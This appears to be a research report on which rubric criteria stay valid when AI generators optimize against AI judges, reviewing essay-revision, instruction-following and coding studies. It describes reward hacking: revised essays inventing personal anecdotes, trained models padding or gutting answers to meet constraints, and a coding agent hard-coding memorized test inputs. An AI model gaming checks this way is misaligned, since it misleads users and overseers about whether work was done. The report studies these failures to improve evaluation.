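# Which Evaluation Criteria Hold Up When AI Generators Optimize for Them

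## How writing is scored by criterion and how scores become rewards

A rubric is a scoring guide for work that has no single right answer. It lists the qualities a reader should look for in a text and describes stronger and weaker work on each. Exam boards have long used rubrics to mark student essays. AI developers now also use them to train language models. One model writes, a second scores the writing against the rubric, and training adjusts the first to earn higher scores.

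Training a language model on a rubric's scores strains the rubric much more than grading students with it does. A student writes the exam essay once, but a model can write thousands for the same marker and adjust to every score, so it will probably find any gap between what the marker rewards and what good writing is. Only some of the rubric's criteria still measure what they were meant to under that pressure, and researchers disagree about which ones do and why.

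### One score or several

Holistic scoring gives an essay a single mark for overall quality. Analytic scoring divides quality into parts and marks each part separately. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, finds the analytic kind often more useful for open-ended tasks, because it shows where a text falls short. In essay marking the parts are usually broad traits. Here is a small rubric with four of them, each scored from 1 to 4:

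| Trait | A score of 1 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventions (spelling, grammar, punctuation, usage) | Errors in most sentences | Almost no errors |
| Organization | Points come in no clear order | Each paragraph makes one point and leads to the next |
| Depth | Repeats what everyone already thinks | Develops an idea and deals with an objection to it |
| Style | Flat and interchangeable | A recognizable voice |

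Suppose one essay gets 4 for conventions, 3 for organization, 2 for depth and 2 for style, while another gets 2, 2, 4 and 3. Both total 11, and a holistic marker might well give them the same grade, even though the first needs more substance and the second needs proofreading.

A criterion is one thing a rubric asks a judge to score. It can be broad, like depth, or narrow, like "the essay states a clear position." Some criteria are checkable, meaning that a program or a stated rule can settle them with little judgment, such as whether every word is spelled correctly. Others, such as voice and originality, are subjective, meaning that competent readers can disagree about them without either being wrong. Many criteria fall in between. Even conventions, which are mostly a matter of rules, include commas that good editors would argue over.

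Australia's national test of persuasive writing has ten criteria, including audience, ideas, paragraphing, punctuation and spelling. *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing* (2015), published by ACARA, the country's curriculum and assessment authority, collects reports from four companies that tried marking the test by machine. One company notes that scores on the ten criteria are highly correlated, since a good writer tends to do well on most of them. A program that mostly counts errors can therefore still make a fair guess at a student essay's score for ideas. The correlation may not hold once an AI model starts writing for the score.

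### How far markers agree

To show that a criterion has stopped measuring quality, researchers need some idea of how well it measured quality before. They usually rely on agreement between markers, and the choice of agreement statistic matters more than one might expect.

The simplest measure of agreement between two markers is exact agreement, the percentage of essays to which they give the same score. *A Comparison of Consensus, Consistency, and Measurement Approaches to Estimating Interrater Reliability* (Stemler, 2004) reports 70% as the usual minimum in the literature. Some matches happen by chance, though, and these are more common on scales with fewer points. Two markers who chose scores at random, using each score equally often, would match on 50% of essays with a yes/no criterion, 25% with a four-point scale and 10% with a ten-point scale. So 70% agreement is a much weaker result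 on a yes/no criterion than on a ten-point scale.

Bunched scores have a similar effect. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021), a study of automated essay scoring, points out that a program that gives every essay the most common score can be counted as right 60% of the time or more without reading any of them. Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement makes the problem worse on short scales. Stemler notes that on a 1–4 scale, such agreement below 90% would be surprising.

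Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is the standard remedy in essay scoring. It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance alone would produce, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which one marker gave score $i$ and the other gave score $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if each marker kept the same mix of scores but assigned them to essays at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

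Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena, in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, give an example in which one marker scores three essays 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 2, 1 and 3. The squared disagreements are 1, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. Pairing the same scores at random would give 4 on average, so QWK is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. If both markers give the third essay a 4 instead of a 3, they still disagree by one point on the same two essays, but QWK rises to 0.78. That is a large increase, and it takes QWK past 0.70, the usual minimum for accepting an automated marker.

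Short scales inflate exact agreement, while long scales tend to inflate QWK. QWK can also be low despite near-perfect agreement when nearly every essay gets the same score. In another example from Doewes and colleagues, two markers agree on more than 99% of 1,000 essays, but QWK is only about 0.49 because chance would have produced almost as much agreement. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models* (Albatarni and Elsayed, 2026) adds that QWK can be unstable or misleading depending on dataset size and score range.

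These quirks can reverse a ranking of criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had an AI judge score chatbot replies and compared its scores with reference labels. On factual accuracy, a yes/no criterion, exact agreement was 87% and unweighted kappa was 0.642. On naturalness, a graded criterion, exact agreement was at most 58%, but QWK was 0.719. These figures don't establish which criterion the judge scored more reliably, and Rao and Callison-Burch warn against using them to rank criteria. The same caution applies to any claim that markers agree more about grammar than about depth.

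The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes at the problem from another side. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays. If real differences contribute a variance of 4 and marking error contributes 1, the ICC is 4/(4+1) = 0.80. Give the same markers a batch of essays that are all about equally good, so that real differences contribute only 1, and the ICC drops to 1/(1+1) = 0.50, although the markers are no more careless than before. (The ICC has several versions. If one marker always scores a point below the other, some versions count that gap as error and others ignore it.)

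### Three ways to push a score up

In this report, optimization means any process that selects text, revises it or trains a model to get a higher score. The generator is the AI model that writes or revises the text, and the training judge is the model or program that produces the score. Careful researchers also use reference judges, which are stronger models or human readers who score the same texts without influencing the process.

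Best-of-n selection takes the least effort. The generator writes n drafts, the judge scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose eight drafts all deserve a 6 and the judge's scores are off by up to a point in either direction. The winner will probably score close to 7 even though it deserves a 6. Selection alone can therefore inflate a score, by an amount that depends partly on how reliable the scoring is.

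In revision on feedback, the judge scores a draft and comments on it, the generator rewrites it, and the cycle repeats without changing the model. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran this loop on college application essays, with GPT-3.5 as both writer and judge. Human and AI ratings kept rising together only on the conventions criterion.

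Reinforcement learning changes the model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small open model on medical and science questions. The model wrote sixteen answers to each question, and a separate AI judge scored each answer using a rubric. The training algorithm then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Over thousands of questions, the model's answers shift toward whatever the judge credits.

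The reward is the number that training is meant to raise, and rubrics are a fairly new source of it. Wolfe describes two older sources in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*. A developer can train a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, which works for almost any task but leaves the standard implicit in the model. A developer can also use a fixed test, such as whether a program runs correctly, which is harder to exploit but only covers tasks with answers a machine can check. A rubric is meant to provide an explicit standard for work that no such test covers, such as essays.

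### The rubric reward

The standard rubric reward is the weighted share of criteria that a text meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Take a rubric with one narrow criterion for each of the four traits, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to criteria labelled essential (1.0), pitfall (0.9), important (0.7) and optional (0.3):

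| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers an objection to its own position (depth) | 1.0 | No |
| Avoids errors of grammar and punctuation (conventions) | 0.9 | Yes |
| Makes one point per paragraph (organization) | 0.7 | Yes |
| Varies the way its sentences open (style) | 0.3 | Yes |

The weights add up to 2.9 and the criteria met account for 1.9 of that, so the reward is 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. (Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark. That did best overall in their tests, at the price of hiding which criterion earned what.)

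A paragraph that took a real objection seriously would earn the missing 0.34, but so would a sentence beginning "Some people may disagree" if the judge wasn't reading closely.

### Drift, saturation and displacement

In that last case, called drift, the training judge's score on a criterion rises while the reference judges' scores on the same criterion do not. For example, an essay might get credit for answering an objection when it only mentions that objections exist. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a way of reducing drift, has both the training judge and a stronger judge grade the model's answers every 20 training steps to check whether their score curves separate. A fixed bias in either judge, such as consistent generosity, moves its whole curve up or down by a constant, so it can neither create a widening gap nor hide one. The method depends on the stronger judge being reasonably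 accurate, and two AI judges may miss the same errors.

A criterion is saturated when nearly every text gets the top score on it, so it no longer separates better from worse. In writing, this happens when every draft is free of grammatical errors and a dull essay gets the same conventions score as a brilliant one. In training like that of Gunjal and colleagues, which compares answers within a group, a criterion that all sixteen answers meet adds the same amount to each, so it doesn't help the model learn which answers are better. It is still useful because an answer that slipped back into bad grammar would lose the credit.

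With displacement, the qualities a rubric rewards improve while the qualities it leaves out get worse. If no criterion mentions length or focus, an essay might answer six objections and deserve credit for doing so, but spend so long on them that its own argument is hard to follow. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report something close to this in medical answers, which became more complete but less accurate and less concise.

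Researchers call it reward hacking when the optimized score goes up while the text moves away from the quality the score is meant to measure. Drift and displacement fit that description, but saturation by itself doesn't, because the grammar in those essays is correct.

"Resists optimization" therefore means something different for each of the three. A criterion resists drift if careful readers would keep agreeing with the training judge's scores. It resists saturation if good generators still differ on it. Resistance to displacement depends on the other criteria in the rubric and their weights, so it isn't really a property of a single criterion. A criterion can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, grammar scores might still be accurate when every essay gets full marks, so someone who calls conventions a robust criterion and someone who calls it useless could both be right.

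Much of the disagreement about which criteria hold up is between four views. The checkability view is that a criterion holds up when a program or a stated rule can determine whether it is met, which is why *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that code can verify from "fuzzy" ones that need a model to interpret the text. The mastery view is that a criterion holds up only until generators learn to satisfy it every time, so the easily checked ones may be the first to stop being informative. The judge view is that almost any criterion can hold up if the judge applying it is good enough, and that drift is mainly the result of a weak judge. The rubric-structure view is that even a perfect judge can't make up for a badly built rubric, because the generator will improve what the rubric rewards at the expense of what it omits.

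## The essay-editing experiment in which only conventions held

In 2024 Pan and colleagues tested whether an AI model that keeps revising an essay to satisfy an AI judge produces a better essay or only a better score. Human readers graded the drafts on the judge's own rubric, so the two sets of scores can be compared one criterion at a time. Only conventions held up, but several of the experiment's other findings don't fit well with the broader conclusion that checkable criteria hold up and subjective ones don't.

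### How the experiment worked

The experiment started with 23 personal essays from college applications. They date from 2019 or earlier, so the applicants almost certainly wrote them without a language model.

An AI author revised each starting essay five times using an AI judge's feedback, producing a sequence of six texts called a trajectory. The same model played both roles under different instructions, GPT-3.5 in one set of runs and GPT-4 in the other. The judge had to suggest improvements even to a good essay, and the author had to make real edits. Neither could declare the essay finished.

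The rubric had four criteria, each scored from 1 to 10. The judge and the human readers also gave an overall score.

| Criterion | What a 9 or 10 requires |
|---|---|
| Conventions | Grammar and punctuation with few or no errors |
| Depth | Reflection that grows out of the events and leaves the reader something to think about |
| Details | Vivid, precise details that support the reflection |
| Style | Natural, expressive writing with a person recognizably behind it |

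The style criterion also covers organization and awareness of the audience. Conventions is the only criterion that mostly involves counting errors.

Pan and colleagues also varied how much history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either the last round or the last three rounds of drafts and comments, which gives four combinations. Running all 23 essays through all four combinations produced 92 trajectories per model.

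They hired 23 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, at $25 an hour to produce the human scores. All were native English speakers with a humanities background, and each began by grading trial essays of known quality. Three of them graded each text, for a total of about 2,800 gradings across both models. No one graded two texts from the same trajectory, so no grader had already seen an earlier version of a draft.

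The experiment had a second AI judge, called the offline judge, in addition to the online judge inside the loop. Both were the same model with the same rubric, but the offline judge saw one essay at a time and its scores never reached the author. The online judge acts as the training judge, although no training takes place, and the offline judge and the human readers act as reference judges.

### Scores by criterion

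GPT-3.5's online judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar overall scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the readers' and levelled off, but the readers' scores fell at the last revision.

Both sets of scores for conventions kept rising. The readers' scores for depth, details and style either stopped improving after the first revision or fell over the last few. So the first round of feedback seems to have helped with the subjective criteria too, and the problems came from the four rounds after it.

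The size of the gaps is hard to estimate because Pan and colleagues plot the criterion scores as curves, without a table of values. They report no significance test for any single criterion and don't say how much the readers agreed with each other, either overall or by criterion. Poor agreement alone wouldn't flatten the readers' curve for depth, because random errors mostly cancel out over dozens of drafts with three readers each. But it would make a small dip in the last rounds harder to trust, and a flat average could hide a split between readers who liked the later drafts and readers who didn't.

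GPT-4 did better. Its judge still scored essays higher than the readers did, but the readers' overall scores were rising again by the later revisions. Pan and colleagues plot GPT-4's scores on each criterion, but they make the claim about conventions only for GPT-3.5. The finding that only conventions held is therefore about one model from late 2023.

They suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Pan, Jones and colleagues (a different Pan) concluded in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that neither prompting nor scale fixes it. But the two groups measured slightly different things. The second group looked at side effects, such as tweets becoming more toxic as a model revised them for engagement, which are closer to displacement than to drift.

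### What the judge had already seen

When GPT-3.5 graded the revised essays as the offline judge, its overall scores stayed close to the human readers'. If it simply couldn't grade depth and style, one would expect it to overrate these essays whenever it graded them.

The amount of history mattered in an odd way, too:

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between online judge and readers (GPT-3.5) |
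|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Clear, and larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

More history didn't always widen the gap between judge and readers. A judge that saw three rounds stayed closer to the readers when its author had seen only one. Pan and colleagues think that an author and a judge with identical histories come to misread the rubric in the same ways, so the author makes changes that this judge credits but other readers don't.

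Pan and colleagues explain the criterion result similarly, arguing that author and judge are susceptible to the same shortcuts on depth, details and style because they are the same model. But the offline judge was also the same model, so it should have been susceptible too, and on the overall score it apparently wasn't. Pan and colleagues never paired an author with a different model as judge, which would have tested their explanation directly.

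The context finding is weaker than it looks in the table. If the gap were 0.8 points with equal histories and 0.4 points with unequal ones, each with a standard error of 0.3, only the larger gap would be statistically significant. But the difference between the two gaps would be 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.42 if they are independent, and could easily be due to chance. Pan and colleagues report no test of the difference between the gaps.

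The context results also cover only overall scores. They don't compare the offline judge with the readers on depth or style, which would be the most useful comparison. If the offline judge matched the readers on depth, then the history was the problem and depth itself could be graded. If it matched them overall only because its errors on different criteria cancelled out, the checkability view would be much more plausible.

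Newer judges are still influenced by what they are told about a text's history. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note saying that the text was a revision and giving its earlier score. They picked the earlier scores at random, all below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, GPT-4.1 by about 0.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by about 0.7. In a test on one text, telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the note didn't remove the shift.

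This supports the idea that a judge's score depends on what came before, but it doesn't explain the inflation in the essay experiment, because scores here went down. The size of the effect also doesn't correspond to how checkable the task is. It was smallest for code review (0.05 points on average) and largest for factual questions (0.34), with creative writing in between (0.28).

A judge probably needs to see the full assignment but can do without its own earlier scores. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what judges saw on seven benchmarks. When a judge couldn't see material that the answers had to respect, revising the answers based on its feedback made them worse on instruction following and question answering.

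### One essay through five revisions

Pan and colleagues print two complete trajectories. The GPT-3.5 one starts from an essay by a student who founded a school choral speaking team, watched 29 members miss a practice, and learned to inspire people instead of forcing them. These are the online judge's scores:

| Text | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
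| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Revision 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Revision 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Revision 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The first revision reworded most of the essay and corrected at least one error by removing a semicolon that had split a sentence in the wrong place. The conventions score rose from 7 to 9, and any editor could confirm that the semicolon was wrong. The second revision changed some phrases in the opening paragraph and added two sentences of reflection at the end, and the depth score rose from 7 to 9.

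The judge and the author then both failed to follow their instructions. The judge praised the second revision but suggested no changes, and the author returned the essay unchanged, so revisions 2 and 3 are identical word for word. For revision 3, the judge repeated its earlier praise but added that the essay needed more detail about how the student built trust and more reflection on what followed. It lowered the details score from 9 to 7 and the depth score from 9 to 8.

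Conventions stayed at 9, but the scores for style and originality didn't change either, and those criteria are no less subjective than depth. The result therefore doesn't clearly show that checkable criteria hold up better. The two scores that fell were for the two things the judge had just criticized, so it may have lowered them simply because of that criticism. Chance may also have played a part, because Pan and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their output vary between runs. The judge was also given a longer history the second time.

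The later revisions show more clearly what the readers may have disliked. The original essay ends with a joke: "Oh, and did I mention that we got into the top 3?" The fourth revision cut the joke and added several lines about empathy, inclusion and "nurturing individual talents." The judge raised the style score from 8 to 9. But the rubric's top band is for writing with a person behind the words, and superficial generalizations belong in its 4–6 band for depth. By those standards, the new ending seems to deserve lower scores than the judge gave it.

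Both printed trajectories include a score for originality, but the rubric that Pan and colleagues say they gave to judges and readers has no such item, though it mentions original ideas under depth. The judge may have used a five-item version of the rubric. This matters most for the overall scores, which wouldn't be quite comparable if the judge counted originality separately and the readers didn't.

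In the GPT-4 trajectory, the revisions added made-up personal examples, which the human readers had no way to catch. The original essay is a short, impersonal piece of advice about happiness. The judge's feedback was to add personal examples, and the author invented a lonely semester "during my college years", although the essay is supposed to be by a college applicant, and then a best friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. After the third revision, the judge gave the essay 10 on every criterion.

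Someone who reads only that draft sees a more personal essay and may well score it higher for depth and details. The rubric doesn't cover whether the stories are true. Some of GPT-4's better agreement with the readers could therefore come from both giving higher scores to invented stories. That would be displacement, with honesty as the quality that got worse.

### Why conventions might have been different

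The invented friend also suggests a simple explanation for GPT-3.5's result. A model can repair a semicolon using only the text in front of it, but real depth in a personal essay has to come from the applicant's memory. Without that material, the model can only generalize or make things up, and the GPT-3.5 author mostly generalized. If so, the criteria that held were the ones the generator had enough information to meet, and their checkability was partly incidental.

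Other differences are just as hard to rule out. Grammar has an end point, since the author has little reason to change a text once it has no errors, while the judge can always recommend more depth. GPT-3.5 was also already good at grammar. Because the rubric had only one checkable criterion, the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. A second checkable criterion, such as whether the essay stays under a word limit, would have helped a good deal.

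The three criteria that failed may not have failed independently, because the judge gave all its scores in a single reply. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, found that scores produced this way reflect a shared impression of the text, known as a halo, and that scoring each criterion in a separate call halved the effect. A favorable overall impression of a draft could have led the online judge to inflate the scores for depth, details and style together. In the table above, all three rise by a point at revision 4 and fall by a point at revision 5.

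Pan and colleagues also had no comparison group in which the author revised without a judge, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from optimizing for a score and how much from rewriting a decent essay five times.

### Related experiments with newer models

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude Sonnet 4 wrote advice for farmers from an analysis of rice yields and then tried to improve it over ten rounds. No judge guided the revisions, but twelve crop scientists and fourteen AI judges scored every version on seven criteria.

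The scientists' average score rose by about a third, peaked at round 3 and then fell below its starting point. Revision can evidently make a text worse even without a score to optimize, so the essay experiment's lack of a comparison group is more worrying. The AI judges scored every criterion 1.4 to 2.3 points too high but ranked the rounds much as the scientists did. This fits the offline judge's good results, since these judges were also outside the loop.

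Scores on five of the seven criteria rose and then fell, while conciseness declined from the start. Scores for cost consideration rose because the model added economic reasoning, although the farm data contained no costs or prices. This is similar to inventing a lawyer friend. These results come from one set of eleven texts, so the exact peak may not be reliable.

A current model may stop revising when it has less room to add material. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, told GPT-5.5 to polish 50 scientific abstracts ten times without changing their content. With randomness turned off, every abstract eventually stopped changing, after an average of 2.6 rounds. An AI judge preferred the final version to the original in all ten cases it compared, but no people read them. Polishing an abstract also puts much less pressure on the text than a judge's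 repeated requests for more.

*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) uses a loop closer to the original and adds the comparison group that the original lacked. GPT-5.6 drafted patents, then revised them using either an AI judge's report or only a request to improve them. With GPT-5.6 in its fastest mode, the judge's score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10 with the report and to 6.33 without it. So most of the gain came from revising at all, at least as measured by the judge's scores.

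A patent attorney separately scored 22 of the drafts. The attorney's scores correlated with the judge's at 0.83 for the quality of the figures and 0.62 for the strength of the disclosure, but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, which define what a patent protects. The judge's and attorney's scores for claims typically differed by only 0.3 points, though, so the drafts may have been too similar on claims for the correlation to show much. On disclosure, the judge scored 3.4 points higher than the attorney despite the higher correlation. Koike-Akino and colleagues don't report the attorney's scores by revision round, so it is unclear whether the attorney would have agreed that the drafts kept improving.

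## The case for rewarding what can be checked

In the patent experiment, an AI judge rated the drafts' disclosures much higher than an attorney did. They would have had little disagreement over a criterion like "the abstract has fewer than 150 words," because a program can count words. According to the checkability view, such criteria are the safest to optimize. This view would also explain why only conventions held up in the essay experiment.

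Anything in a text can sway the AI judge scoring it, including a confident tone or a sentence announcing that the essay has answered its critics. A word count, by contrast, depends only on how many words the text contains.

A program also gives the same text the same score every time, and AI judges often don't. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected a group of sixteen responses to each of 100 prompts with explicit requirements, such as a set number of paragraphs, and scored the same responses ten times. With AI judges alone, responses moved from one side of their group's average to the other between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding program checks cut that to 11.8%. Training compares each response with its group's average, so it would encourage a response that switches sides on one occasion and discourage it on another.

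The last argument for rewarding what can be checked is that errors in the check are easier to fix. If a word counter miscounts hyphenated words, a developer can find and correct the faulty line of code, but there is no such line to correct when a judge misjudges depth.

Wolfe says these properties make very long training runs practical. Reward models that learn from human preferences tend to learn accidental features such as length, and the generator exploits those features more as training continues.

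### Checks in mathematics, code and instruction following

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In mathematics, a program finds the final answer in the model's response and compares it with the known answer, ideally treating 4/6 and 2/3 as equal. In coding, a program runs the model's code on a set of tests. Either way, the reward is a rubric with a single pass-or-fail criterion.

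Instruction following is closer to writing. A prompt combines an ordinary request with constraints on the form of the answer, such as "mention at least three different people" or "use twice as many statements as questions." In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote a short Python function to check each constraint. They attached up to six constraints to a request, had the model write sixteen responses, and rewarded each one for the constraints it met.

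They tested the result on IFEval, an older benchmark with 25 types of constraint, and on their own IFBench, which has 58 types that the model never saw in training. The score of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The IFBench gain is more impressive because the model can't have got it by memorizing the training constraints.

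### Routing each criterion to a program or a judge

Most writing tasks are only partly checkable. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, from a team at Huawei, deals with this by deciding for each criterion whether it can be checked. The team worked on questions about images, such as reading a chart or counting objects, but much of the design could carry over to essays.

Several AI models draft a rubric for each question, and a further step merges the drafts. Each criterion gets a weight from 1 to 3 and is labeled essential or additional. If a criterion can be checked against a fixed value, the rubric also names a program from a small library to check it. These programs compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists or positions in an image. About 61% of the criteria in the team's test set had such a program.

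A language model still has to find the relevant value in the response before the program can compare it with the correct one. The team lets the model copy out a value but not judge whether the response is correct. Otherwise, a rubric could turn "correctly says that the man is wearing a red hat" into a true/false value, and the model's answer of "true" would count as verified. An AI judge scores criteria that don't fit any program as 0, 0.5 or 1.

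The method also limits the information each model gets. The extractor doesn't get the correct value, because it might copy that instead of what the response says. Neither the extractor nor the judge gets the image, because a model that can work out the answer from the image may attribute that answer to the response. The judge gets a written reference to compare with the response.

One test case shows the kind of error this design prevents. The question was which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the correct answer was the boiler. The response described combustion at length and mentioned "the main heat exchange vessel," but never named the part. An AI judge gave it full credit because the description fits a boiler. The extracting model found no answer to copy, so the program gave the response 0.

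The scores then go through two adjustments. The first spreads out scores that have bunched together. If three responses to the same question score 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 on a criterion, and all three are above the pass threshold, they become 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00, so that training can tell them apart. The second stops a response from making up for a serious failure elsewhere:

$$R = m_{\text{content}} \cdot m_{\text{format}} \cdot \sum_k w_k \tilde{s}_k$$

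Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\tilde{s}_k$ is its adjusted score. The term $m_{\text{content}}$ drops from 1 to 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, and $m_{\text{format}}$ drops to 0 for faults such as endless repetition. An essay that never states a position would therefore earn no reward, however well it did on the additional criteria, whereas a plain weighted average could still give it most of the reward.

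To test the scoring, the team wrote 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four types, and counted how often each version of the method gave a response credit it hadn't earned. The table leaves out the fourth type, irrelevant responses, which rarely got unearned credit from any version.

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary responses | False credit: no final answer | False credit: wrong but plausible | False credit: written to fool the scorer |
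|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No programs, judge only | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

On ordinary responses the versions are nearly indistinguishable, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to use programs. The differences on bad responses are modest, but the team argues that they matter more in training, where the generator can find an error and repeat it. Hiding the correct values helped about as much as using programs did.

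A more detailed breakdown is less favorable to checkable criteria. On responses written to fool the scorer, the full method gave false credit on 21.4% of checkable criteria and 13.7% of judged ones. The program receives only what a model extracts from the response, and a response that hints at the right answer can still lead that model to fill it in. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the checkable and judged criteria covered different things, and the comparison with and without programs still favors programs. But there is "no judge to persuade" only when the check needs no model at all, as with a word count.

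In training, the method raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score across 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Rewarding only the final answer, the purely checkable approach, raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4, and the gains levelled off or reversed sooner on many benchmarks. These results support using programs wherever they fit, but not limiting a reward to what programs can check.

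### Adding checks to rewards for writing

Weng and colleagues applied a similar idea to open-ended writing. For each prompt, one AI model writes a rubric. Another looks for requirements that a program can settle, such as word counts and required phrases, and writes a Python function for each. AI judges handle everything else, including an overall quality score. When a prompt has at least one checkable requirement, the reward is:

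$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

The rubric score is $s_r$, the share of program checks passed is $s_c$, and the overall score is $s_g$, all between 0 and 1. The weight $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, so the checks' share of the reward rises from a third to half, whether the prompt has one checkable requirement or five. A story's word limit can count for as much as the entire rubric, which seems like a lot.

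Even so, adding the checks didn't hurt the writing. Weng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without them:

| Benchmark | Judged scores only | Judged scores and program checks |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 65.7 | 69.2 |
| IFBench | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| WritingBench (AI-judged writing) | 58.4 | 59.3 |

Most of the gain was in following constraints. The 0.9-point gain on WritingBench is small, given that scores typically varied by about half a point between runs. In a blind comparison of 150 pairs of responses, a majority of three non-expert readers preferred the fully trained model's response in 51% of pairs and the original model's in 9%, and the rest were ties. That supports the reward as a whole but doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

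*VerIF* (2025) tested a reward that combined program checks with an AI judge by removing each part in turn. With both parts, the IFEval score was 84.5, compared with 76.2 without the program checks and 74.7 without the judge. On CFBench, another instruction-following test, removing the program checks raised the score slightly, from 72.0 to 73.0, but removing the judge lowered it to 59.0.

### Passing the check and missing the point

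One objection is that a response can satisfy a check and still be useless. In the instruction-following experiment, Tülu 3 got better at following constraints, but its score on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to rate general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and also required at least 972 words and several unrelated keywords. The trained model just repeated the keywords over and over.

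Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found the same trade-off in all five model setups they trained. On average, the share of constraints met on IFBench rose from 27% to 45%, while response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. When a user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points, one model listed the four words with "!?!?" in front of each but didn't define them.

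Often the model could have met the constraint with a better answer. Another user asked what a piece of code does and wanted no word used more than five times. Before training, the model gave a decent explanation that met the constraint, but after training its entire response was "config." Where responses met their constraints both before and after training, quality fell by 1.3 points on average.

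Large commercial models have the problem too. Three AI judges gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to one request an average quality score of 9.33. When Yoon and colleagues added a requirement to include exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00. The models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality.

AI judges produced all of these quality ratings, and the checkability view gives reason to distrust such judges. Even without the ratings, anyone can see that "config" is a bad explanation.

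The responses met their constraints, and any reader who counted would get the same result as the program. So the constraint scores didn't drift, and the checkability view was right on that point. The failure was displacement, because the reward didn't measure whether the responses answered the question.

A program can check a word limit completely, but tests of computer code check only a sample of what working software has to do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. While they worked, the agents could see and run tests of individual features, but not a second set of tests that combined those features as a real user would. For a database, separate visible tests might cover joining two tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

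Every agent could pass nearly all of the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Another submission was supposed to be a compiler but was 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorized test inputs. The test score rose without the software getting correspondingly better, so drift can happen even when no judge is involved.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too strong. An agent can write features that fail to work together without exploiting anything, and the gap was larger for weaker models and bigger projects, where ordinary failure is also more likely. The memorized compiler is much harder to explain as ordinary failure. The agents were also using the tests to revise their work, not training on them.

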